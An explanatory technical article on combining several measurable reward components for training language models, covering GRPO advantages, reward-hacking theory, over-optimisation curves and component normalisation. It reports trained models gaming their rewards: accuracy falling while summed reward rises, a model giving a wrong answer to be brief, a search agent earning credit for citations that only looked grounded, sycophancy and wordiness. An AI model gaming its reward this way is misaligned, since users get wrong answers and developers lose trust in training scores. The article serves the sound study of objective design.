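# Specifying an AI system's objective from several measurable components when training will over-optimise it

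## Why objectives have several components, and the terms needed to discuss them

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score stands in for what the developers want, which usually has several parts. An answer from a language model (a program that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time) should be right, readable, safe and no longer than necessary, and no single measurement covers all of that. Developers therefore measure several things and combine the results into one number. Training then raises that number through whatever changes work, including some that make the system worse. Developers need to choose and combine the measurements so that few harmful changes raise the number, and to notice when training has made one.

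### A model that answers mathematics problems

Three small programs might score each response from a language model training on mathematics problems, each giving 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. The correctness check tests whether the final answer matches the known one, the format check whether the reasoning and the answer are in the required places, and the brevity check whether the response stays under a set number of tokens. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) train on these same three qualities in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, and similar combinations are common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, sums an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the right format, and adds a term for overlong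 responses.

A designer can sometimes use fewer components. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, reports that some teams reward accuracy alone, and that one found a well-designed prompt was enough for the model to learn the format. Other qualities need their own reward. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, on accuracy and format only. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its responses grew steadily longer and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a score for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language stable, left mathematics performance about the same and slightly reduced coding performance.

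Training a model to give shorter answers can also make it less accurate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) lists a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that uses 13,213 tokens per answer on one test set and gets 52.4% right. One version trained for length used 7,548 tokens and got 47.9%, while another used 4,931 and got 51.7%. The loss in accuracy evidently depends as much on how the designer rewards brevity as on how much shorter the answers become.

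Training cannot maximise several scores without a rule for trading them off against each other. Suppose one response is correct but long and badly laid out, and another is wrong but short and tidy. Neither scores higher on every component, so somebody has to decide how much brevity and tidiness matter relative to correctness before we can say which is better. Training needs that decision for every pair of responses, because each update makes some responses more likely at the expense of others. Assigning each response a single number settles all these comparisons.

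A *component* is one measured quantity, such as the correctness check. With K components, a response has a vector of scores **r** = (r₁, …, r_K). An *aggregation rule* is a function f that turns this vector into one number, f(**r**). The most common rule is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K. The resulting training signal is the *composite objective*. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, which usually nobody can write down in full, and a *proxy* is any measurable stand-in for it. The composite objective is a proxy even when every component is exact, because f may weight the components differently from the way the designer would.

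### What training does with the number

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, each response receives a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, written π. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The *base model*, π₀, is the model before this training began.

A policy that shifts freely may drift into text on which the scores no longer mean much. Designers therefore often subtract a charge for moving away from the base model, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

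KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log π(y) − log π₀(y).

The KL divergence measures how much more probable responses sampled from the trained model have become than they were under the base model. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. It is measured in nats, and at one nat the typical sampled response has become about 2.7 times as likely. Training maximises the average of f(**r**) minus c times the KL divergence, where the designer sets c.

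The penalty coefficient c varies a good deal in practice. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 0.04. DeepSeek-R1's developers used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can move from its starting point. Other work on mathematics omits the penalty altogether, including *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which does so for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). A composite objective for mathematics may therefore be optimised without any penalty for moving away from a reference model.

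DeepSeekMath also introduced the training method in most of this work, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses. Each response gets an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training reinforces it (if positive) or suppresses it (if negative):

Aᵢ = (score of response i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Here is one group of four responses, with the three components simply added. The last column gives the advantages the same responses would get from correctness alone.

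| Response | Correct | Format | Brief | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, tidy, long | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| B: wrong, tidy, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| C: right, untidy, long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| D: wrong, tidy, long | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The sums have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so a sum of 2 becomes (2 − 1.5)/0.5 = +1 and a sum of 1 becomes −1. Although all three checks worked as intended, training on the sum reinforces the wrong answer B as strongly as the right answer A, and suppresses the right answer C.

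Only differences within the group matter. Adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing, and a component on which all four responses score the same has no influence on that update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. A single correct response among eight gets an advantage of +2.6, compared with +1 when half are correct.

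### When a proxy and the true objective disagree

The usual formal definition of the danger comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) what it earns under another. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

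J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true objective, moving from policy π to π′ improves the score on the proxy but worsens it on the true objective. Training that makes such a move is called *reward hacking*.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the proxy gives credit only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy gives credit for the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one, even though it omits the kitchen.

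The proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones such as language models, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For finite sets of policies, by contrast, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the original theorem and confirms that useful unhackable proxies exist in all but degenerate cases.

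The definition is very strict, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also remarks. One reversed pair anywhere in the set makes an objective hackable, even if training would never go near it. Nearly every composite objective meets this definition, so the label hardly distinguishes a good design from a bad one. A designer needs to know how far training can go before the reversal happens.

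### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured that distance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold model's score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses without further training, and the one the proxy scores highest is selected.

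The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it, flattened, and fell. *Over-optimisation* is training beyond that peak. With d = √KL as the distance from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the decay. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, so a smaller β moves the peak further out and makes it higher. Larger proxy models had smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

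Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score, which might otherwise merely level off, mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for instance, the proxy score keeps rising with length far past the point where length helps. Well-behaved independent noise in the proxy would not cause such a fall. Selecting on the true score plus such noise would waste some effort on the noise, half of it if the noise and true score varied equally, but would still raise the true score.

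"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. With the penalty, the gold score stopped rising sooner and was no higher at any given KL distance from the starting model, though the paper warns that this may depend on its settings. Its synthetic design also leaves out any gap between what people label as better and what they want.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the curve and limited what one can infer from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The decline remained after correcting for length. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) compared training runs that branched from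 one point and found that those that moved further in KL did worse on the gold score, with a rank correlation of −0.89, and −0.77 in a replication.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence from the base model. Moving further from the base model therefore increases the gain only until the KL reaches about log M, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles that limit. The formula closely fits their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but plain log M fits almost as well (0.990). They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of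 sampled responses, but did not train a policy.

The true score does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy equal to the true score plus a constant is wrong everywhere but harmless, while other errors can make the true score decline from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what looks like such a decline in a GRPO run on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33, at a logged KL below 0.01. KL logs often average over tokens. If this one did, a response of several hundred tokens had moved by a nat or more, so the figure is hard to compare with Gao's scale. The run does show that a small logged KL does not prove that training is safe. The choice of KL is also open to question, since *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026)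 cites a proof that a penalty based on χ² divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot.

### Three ways for a composite objective to fail

Gao's experiments have one proxy and one source of error. A composite objective can go wrong in more places, and each needs a different repair.

A quality may be missing from the vector. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning, and neither the accuracy score nor the format score depended on which language it used. Changing f would not have helped, because f can only combine the scores it receives.

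A component may be a poor measure of the quality it is meant to measure. When DeepSeek used a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming contests declined. DeepSeek therefore did not use learned reward models for mathematics and code, and in the last stage of training it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Gao's curve describes failures of this kind.

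Sound components may also combine badly, as in the group of four above. Yuan and colleagues recorded this in the running example, with equal weights. Over five training steps, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because format and brevity climbed almost to their maximum. That is a short stretch of one run, but *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across several models. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone used 205 tokens and gave the correct answer, 4, while the same model trained on correctness plus brevity used 8 tokens and answered 1. To isolate the failure, Li, Woo and colleagues assume that the true objective is a function f* of the same components, so that nothing is missing or mismeasured and only the rule for combining them is wrong. They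 also prove, for a simplified model of training, that easily earned components dominate under any rule that treats all components alike.

Real cases can mix these causes. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026) was trained on a weighted sum that gave separate credit for searching, citing and formatting. Its reward was near 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The paper attributes this to the shape of the reward, but the agent also earned credit for citations that only looked grounded, which is a measurement fault.

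Logging each component's score separately during training helps to tell the causes apart. If the components are combined badly, the log shows one score falling while the total rises. If a component is measured badly, its score looks normal, and only a fresh, independent check of the same quality reveals the problem. If a quality is missing from the objective, its absence doesn't show up in any score, so somebody has to read the responses.

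## Choosing the components, and the cost of leaving one out

The designer should first list every quality that matters, whether or not anyone can measure it, and then estimate what each measurement would cost. For the mathematics model, the list might look like this.

| Quality | Possible measurement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | Compare with the known answer | Almost nothing |
| Required format | Search for the expected markers | Almost nothing |
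| Brevity | Count tokens | Almost nothing |
| Valid reasoning at every step | An expert, or another model acting as a judge, reads the solution | High for an expert; lower but less reliable for a judge |
| An explanation that students can follow | Ratings from students | High |
| Lasting benefit to a student's learning | None that is practical during training | – |

The components of the running example are the three qualities in the table that are cheap to measure. For each of the others, the designer can pay to measure it, find a cheaper proxy, protect it in another way (such as with a minimum standard), or leave it out.

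Designers omit components both deliberately and by oversight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards with contracts, which have gaps for much the same reasons. People who draft contracts fail to foresee every circumstance, skip unlikely ones to save drafting costs, drop terms that no court could verify, and leave some matters to later renegotiation. Reward designers fail to foresee side effects, save on engineering, drop qualities that no known technique can teach, and plan to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

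Leaving something out of a reward usually does more damage than leaving it out of a contract. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, even though the contract does not mention vases, because law, custom and reputation penalise breaking it. A robot trained only on the number of boxes moved has no such reason to avoid the vase.

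### Why rewarding the measurable part can backfire

Economists studying employees worked out what happens to omitted qualities. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure output well. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics thought they would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

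In the model, an agent (the teacher) divides effort between tasks, at a personal cost C that depends on how much effort goes into each. The principal (the school) values the results at B, but sees only noisy measurements of some tasks, and pays a wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. Let task 1 be basic skills, which the school can test, and task 2 higher-order thinking, which it cannot. If the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus for basic skills is

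α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, built from second derivatives of the cost function, is the amount of effort the teacher withdraws from thinking skills for each extra unit spent on basic skills. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the extra basic teaching minus the value of the thinking-skills teaching it displaces.

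Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 whether it goes to test preparation or to teaching thinking skills. If an extra unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of teaching thinking skills, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the best bonus is zero, no matter how accurate the test is. But if teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, so that the teacher spends an extra half unit on them, the ratio is −0.5 and the best bonus is 1.5. If the teacher dislikes risk, noise in the test is a reason to make the bonus smaller.

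Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, for a building contractor who divides attention between finishing on time and careful work, when the homeowner can measure only the first. They assume that the job is worthless without careful work, and that the contractor will put in some hours for a fixed wage and does not mind how they are split. If there is any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will give all their attention to punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus at all. The proof depends on the contractor being willing to do some careful work without a bonus, since otherwise removing the bonus would achieve nothing.

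How firms pay people offers some support for the theory. In the electronics industry, how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent representatives. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that someone else owns.

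### From employees to trained models

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to rewards. Designers of a self-driving car can easily reward a fast journey without speeding or crashing, but they have trouble rewarding the small courtesies that keep traffic flowing. A strong reward for speed may remove those courtesies, so it may be better for designers to reward speed less than they could, or not at all.

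A language model doesn't value leisure or dislike work, so the scarce resource must be something other than effort. It could be response length. If the model has 500 tokens, any it uses to explain a step are unavailable for checking the answer, and rewarding brevity makes the shortage worse. Probability is also limited, since making one style of response more likely makes others less likely. The counterpart of the contractor's unpaid careful work is a base model's ability to explain a solution, to some extent, before anyone rewards it for doing so. Training on other qualities can erode that ability.

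Some qualities do not compete in this way. A model needs only a few tokens to put its answer in the required place, so a format reward displaces little, at least once the model has learned the format. Before adding a component, a designer should therefore ask what a model would give up to score well on it.

### A theorem about the qualities left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the most pessimistic case, in which optimisation continues indefinitely. They describe the world by L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each with a lower bound bᵢ. People's true utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so having less of one always leaves room for more of another. The proxy depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of those.

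Their first theorem states that if optimising the proxy leads to a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its bound, reducing it slightly would free resources that the optimiser could use to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose they start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total utility of 16. Raising revenue and engagement at first increases total utility, which along one possible path reaches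 its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still rise, and it peaks when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, by which point total utility has fallen to 14.1.

The loss in this example is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. More precisely, for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee harm.

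One of the two proposed remedies is to refer to the full state in the objective and forbid any change to attributes the proxy leaves out. Utility then depends only on the attributes in the proxy, so a designer who knows how utility depends on them can let the system optimise freely.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, the designer includes the J attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. In the recommendation example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes have the highest. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25 and the other two about 0.08, so the designer's choice of proxy is correct. Once all four reach 5, diversity and well-being should replace revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure improves utility if the system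 changes the world slowly relative to the designer's updates, and if it lowers attributes outside the proxy only when that frees resources for those in it. Without the second assumption, the only plan guaranteed to do no harm is to switch the system off at once. By combining the two remedies, the designer can reach the best possible state.

### How far the theorem applies

Both remedies require knowledge that designers usually lack. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes requires the true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could use it as the objective. The reviewer also doubted that holding the unmentioned attributes constant was desirable. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the system would have to keep cutting it back. Another reviewer wrote that the proofs rely heavily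 on the assumption that everything rises with every attribute.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It is too weak in one way, because whether optimising an incomplete proxy does harm depends on how good things were before. For example, if utility is x + y, where neither attribute can fall below zero and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, compactness holds. Maximising x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but slightly better than one of (2, 2), where it is 4.

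Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that at least one unmentioned attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, optimising the proxy to the end leaves the world worse than it is now. A designer can at least try to judge whether this condition holds. For example, if the base model already gives usable explanations, the designer can ask whether a model that gave none, but scored as high as possible on correctness and brevity, would be worse overall. It probably would be for a tutoring product, but probably not for a program that only passes final answers to another program, in which case the designer can leave explanation out.

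These results describe the eventual outcome of unlimited optimisation but give no estimate of how quickly the harm arrives. They also assume that the proxy omits some attributes entirely. Neth notes that a proxy may instead include every attribute but give them the wrong weights, or substitute a correlated quantity for the one that matters.

### How much effort moves

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to trained AI systems and try to predict which qualities will suffer. A system divides a budget of effort among N qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The designer values quality i at wᵢ. The evaluation covers K of the qualities, with reward weights rᵢ, and the system behaves as if it were maximising a sum with the following *effective weights*:

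- for a measured quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. The designer's own values, to the extent that the system has absorbed them, drive the rest. A quality's *distortion index* is its effective weight divided by its true weight wᵢ.

Suppose a designer values correctness, brevity and clear explanation equally. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 3. The evaluation rewards correctness and brevity at their true weight of 1 and omits explanation. With λ = 0.8, the effective weights are 1, 1 and 0.2. At the optimum, moving a little effort from one quality to another brings no gain. Because each quality is the square root of its effort, the optimal effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight.

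| | Effective weight | Best effort | Actual effort | Best quality | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 1.47 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Brevity | 1 | 1 | 1.47 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Explanation | 0.2 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |

Explanation loses about three quarters of its quality, and the true value of the result falls by 11%. But the measured score rises from 2 to about 2.43, so a designer who watches only the two measured components sees a 21% improvement. Diminishing returns make the overall loss small compared with the loss in explanation, because the effort taken from explanation still does some good elsewhere. The damage would be far greater if a clear explanation were essential, as careful work is for the homeowner.

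Wang and Huang suggest computing the index before deployment. For a learned reward model, a designer could estimate rᵢ from how much the score changes when a quality changes, and ask experts for the true weights. Their examples include two familiar faults of language models, sycophancy and wordiness. If human raters prefer agreeable answers more than the designer does, the index for user satisfaction is high and the model becomes sycophantic. If longer answers score better but the designer wants concise ones, the model becomes wordy.

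The index is useful for comparing equally valued qualities, but the fixed threshold that Wang and Huang attach to it does not work. They state that an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 means too little. In the example, correctness has an index of exactly 1 and gets 47% too much effort. If the evaluation rewarded correctness and brevity at 0.9 instead of 1, each would have an index of 0.92 and still get about 1.47 units. The effort a quality receives depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. Because all unmeasured qualities have the same index, 1 − λ, the designer cannot tell from the index alone which of them to measure next.

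### Whether distortion is inevitable, and whether more tools make it worse

Wang and Huang make two stronger claims, but their proofs do not fully support either. The first is that reward hacking follows from assumptions no alignment researcher would deny, whatever the training method. The second is that its severity grows without limit as systems gain tools such as web search or code execution.

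The crucial assumption in Wang and Huang's argument that distortion is inevitable is that the evaluation reports fewer numbers than there are qualities. They don't restrict how it computes those numbers, so it could report a single score equal to the designer's true value, w₁q₁ + … + w_N q_N. Maximising that score gives exactly the effort the designer wants, even though it reduces many qualities to one number. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but if the score is the true value, the designer needs no other direction. Their proof works because the model also assumes that the evaluation measures some qualities separately and ignores the rest. Many real objectives do this, since nobody can write down the true value. Distortion is therefore likely in practice, but the reason is the limit on what designers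 can measure, which has little to do with the number of scores.

Each tool an AI system uses adds at least one quality to measure, such as whether the system used it correctly, and many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one was suitable input for the other. If every pair counts, 10 tools add at least 55 qualities and 100 tools add at least 5,050. An evaluation team that adds three checks for each tool would cover at most 55% of the qualities with 10 tools and 6% with 100. This fall in coverage follows from the assumptions, but it may matter less than it seems, because many pairs are unimportant and one test of whether the whole task succeeded can catch faults in many pairs.

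Wang and Huang conclude that harm grows as coverage falls by assuming that an evaluation distorts more when it covers less, but their own model contradicts this assumption. The next table extends the example to many equally valued qualities, again with square-root returns, true weights for everything measured and λ = 0.8.

| Share of qualities measured | Loss of true value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
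| 67% | 11% |
| 33% | 22% |
| 17% | 25% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0% | 0% |

The loss is greatest when the evaluation covers about a sixth of the qualities. It disappears when the evaluation covers none, because the system then follows the values it has already absorbed. Concentrating more reward on the few measured qualities would change these figures, but the loss could never exceed the total value available to the system.

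The last row also shows a limitation of the model. It assumes that the system uses its whole budget productively without any reward, so rewards can only misdirect effort. Real training also teaches a system to do things it could not do before. Wang and Huang suggest a useful test in which one base model is given more and more tools while researchers record what happens to the qualities that nobody scores. They report no experiments.

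### Qualities that support one another

In all these models, qualities compete for a limited resource, but many qualities help each other. On a hard problem, a model that reasons carefully is more likely to reach the right answer, so rewarding correct answers can improve the reasoning even though no component measures it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative in this case, and the best reward on the measured quality is stronger than that quality's value alone would justify. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem no longer applies, because reducing an attribute left out of the objective may not free any resources for the optimiser to use.

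Wang and Huang allow for such links but say that they only weaken the distortion. Suppose, in the example, that half of the effort spent on correctness also counts towards explanation, because working a problem out properly produces most of what a reader needs. With the same effective weights, the system now spends 1.70 units on correctness, 1.30 on brevity and nothing directly on explanation. The quality of explanation still rises from 0.24 to 0.92, and the total is 3.37 out of a possible 3.43, so the loss falls from 11% to less than 2%.

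Whether two qualities support each other can depend on the prompt. On an easy problem, for example, a model may recall the right answer without any reasoning. It can also depend on the other components, since a strict length limit makes reasoning and brevity compete even where reasoning and correctness do not. A designer can look for these links by training briefly on one component and measuring the other qualities on a sample of responses, including those too expensive to measure throughout training.

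### When to add a component, leave one out, or train less

Measuring another quality is worthwhile if omitting it would lose more value than measuring it would. Neth calls the gap between the best achievable value and the value at the proxy's optimum the *ideal proxy loss*. In the example with competing qualities, the gap is 0.33, so a designer should accept losing up to that much value to measure explanation soundly. If improving correctness also improves explanation, the gap is only 0.06, and a measurement that takes many resources is probably a waste. Soundness matters as much as the resources required, because if the new component rewards something that merely resembles a good explanation, such as the number of steps written out, the model will produce more steps.

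Leaving out a measurable component makes sense when the model already has the quality, or when rewarding it would displace something more valuable. It is risky if all the optimisation pressure then falls on the remaining components. In the three-quality example, dropping the reward for brevity and keeping the one for correctness lowers the true value from 2.67 to 2.33, because the system then neglects two qualities. Keeping both rewards but reducing each to a quarter of its size raises the true value to 2.89.

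With GRPO, however, multiplying every component by a quarter leaves the advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion. To get the effect of Holmstrom and Milgrom's weak bonus, a designer has to increase the KL penalty or train for fewer steps. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different workers. A developer could similarly train one model to solve problems and use another, with no reward for brevity or correctness, to explain the solutions.

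There is a case for limiting optimisation even when no component has been left out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a railway junction where a system sets two switches. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The system learns the first three values correctly but values the crash at 1. Cross and colleagues prove that when people rate no outcome as perfect, an error about a single outcome is enough to allow such a catastrophe under unlimited optimisation. Their proof establishes that such errors are possible, but not how likely training is to produce one.

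Limited optimisation can still do well with the same faulty values. Maximising them with a KL penalty of coefficient c multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e^(value/c) and then rescales, so a smaller c means stronger optimisation. Suppose the starting policy crashes the trains 1% of the time and chooses each of the other outcomes 33% of the time.

| Penalty coefficient c | Average value to people |
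|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.025 | 0.34 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 |

Cross and colleagues favour systems that limit optimisation by design, such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of possible actions. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 20% of what the starting policy would do crashes the trains 5% of the time and otherwise sends both straight, so it averages about 0.86. In both calculations the safety comes from the starting policy, which rarely crashes the trains. If the starting policy crashed them a quarter of the time, optimising with a penalty of c = 0.1 would lower the average value from 0.5 to about 0.26, and the designer would do better not to optimise these values at all.

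## Putting the components on one scale and handling those that overlap

If correctness and format have the same weight, the one whose scores vary more has more influence on training, because GRPO learns only from differences between responses. The *nominal weight* of a component is the number the designer writes into the objective. Its *effective weight* is that number times the standard deviation of the component's scores.

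Suppose that 5% of responses give the right answer and half use the right format. A pass/fail score with pass rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 for correctness and 0.5 for format. Under equal nominal weights, format therefore contributes 2.3 times as much variation as correctness. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure influence as the correlation between a component's score and the final advantage:

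correlation for component i = (σᵢ² + X) / (σσᵢ).

Here σᵢ is the component's standard deviation, σ is that of the total, and X is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. If the components are uncorrelated, the expression reduces to σᵢ/σ, which is 0.40 for correctness and 0.92 for format.

Effective weights also change during training. Once 99% of responses have the right format, the standard deviation of the format score is down to 0.10. If 30% of answers are correct by then, the standard deviation of the correctness score is 0.46. Correctness then has a larger effective weight than format, which reverses the earlier balance even though the assigned weights have not changed.

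Whether this needs correcting depends on what the designer means by a weight. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that if equal weights mean that one more correct answer is worth one more tidy layout, adding the raw scores is already correct. Dividing each score by its standard deviation would make a correct answer in the example worth 2.3 tidy layouts. Normalisation suits a designer who wants components to have equal influence, or whose scores come in arbitrary units.

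### Normalising each component separately

GRPO also loses information when it normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper by NVIDIA researchers, illustrates this with two groups of two responses and two pass/fail components. In the first group, one response fails both checks and the other passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In the second, one response fails both and the other passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is twice as large in the second group, gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, so a response that passes both checks gets no larger an advantage than one that passes a single check. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1.

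Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), has three steps:

1. For each component, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation. A component on which all responses tie contributes zero.
2. Multiply each result by the component's weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation, so that extra components do not make the updates larger.

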